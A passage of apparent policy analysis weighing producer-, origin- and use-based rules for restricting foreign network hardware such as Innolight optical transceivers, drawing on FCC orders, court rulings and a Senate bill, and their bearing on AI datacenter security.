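| Innolight, built in America with enough American parts | Blocked | Allowed | Barred only from sensitive federal systems |

The producer rule fits the risk of compromise best, because it is based on which company writes the firmware. It fails when the producer is hidden, as with Crypto AG and Hezbollah's pagers. Alongside the July component order, the FCC proposed measures that would help, including rules for products that one company makes and another sells under its own name, and lists of the hardware and software parts inside devices. It also proposed time limits on authorisations, which would gradually remove the protection for older models.

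A rule based on where equipment is made better addresses the risk of a cut-off. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect that a transceiver entry following the recent pattern would cover American-designed modules assembled abroad, although the press described the draft as a ban on Chinese ones. In the short run, that could hurt the companies that Washington hopes will replace Innolight, so the exemptions would matter more than the rule itself. Exemptions so far have required companies to move production to the United States, which reduces dependence on foreign factories but doesn't show that anybody has checked the firmware. A domestic factory would still need Chinese indium phosphide.

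A rule that restricts equipment only for certain uses costs least because it covers the fewest sites, but it requires a clear definition of those uses. The FCC's entries for Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera apply only to certain purposes, including the surveillance of critical infrastructure. In 2024 a federal court threw out the commission's definition of critical infrastructure as too broad. The FCC didn't adopt a new definition until the July 2026 order, so part of its June ban was delayed.

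The Senate bill avoids some of this trouble by covering only government systems. A rule on hardware use written for AI security would have to cover private datacenters too. It could restrict what developers buy for those datacenters and also require them to encrypt traffic and use more than one supplier.
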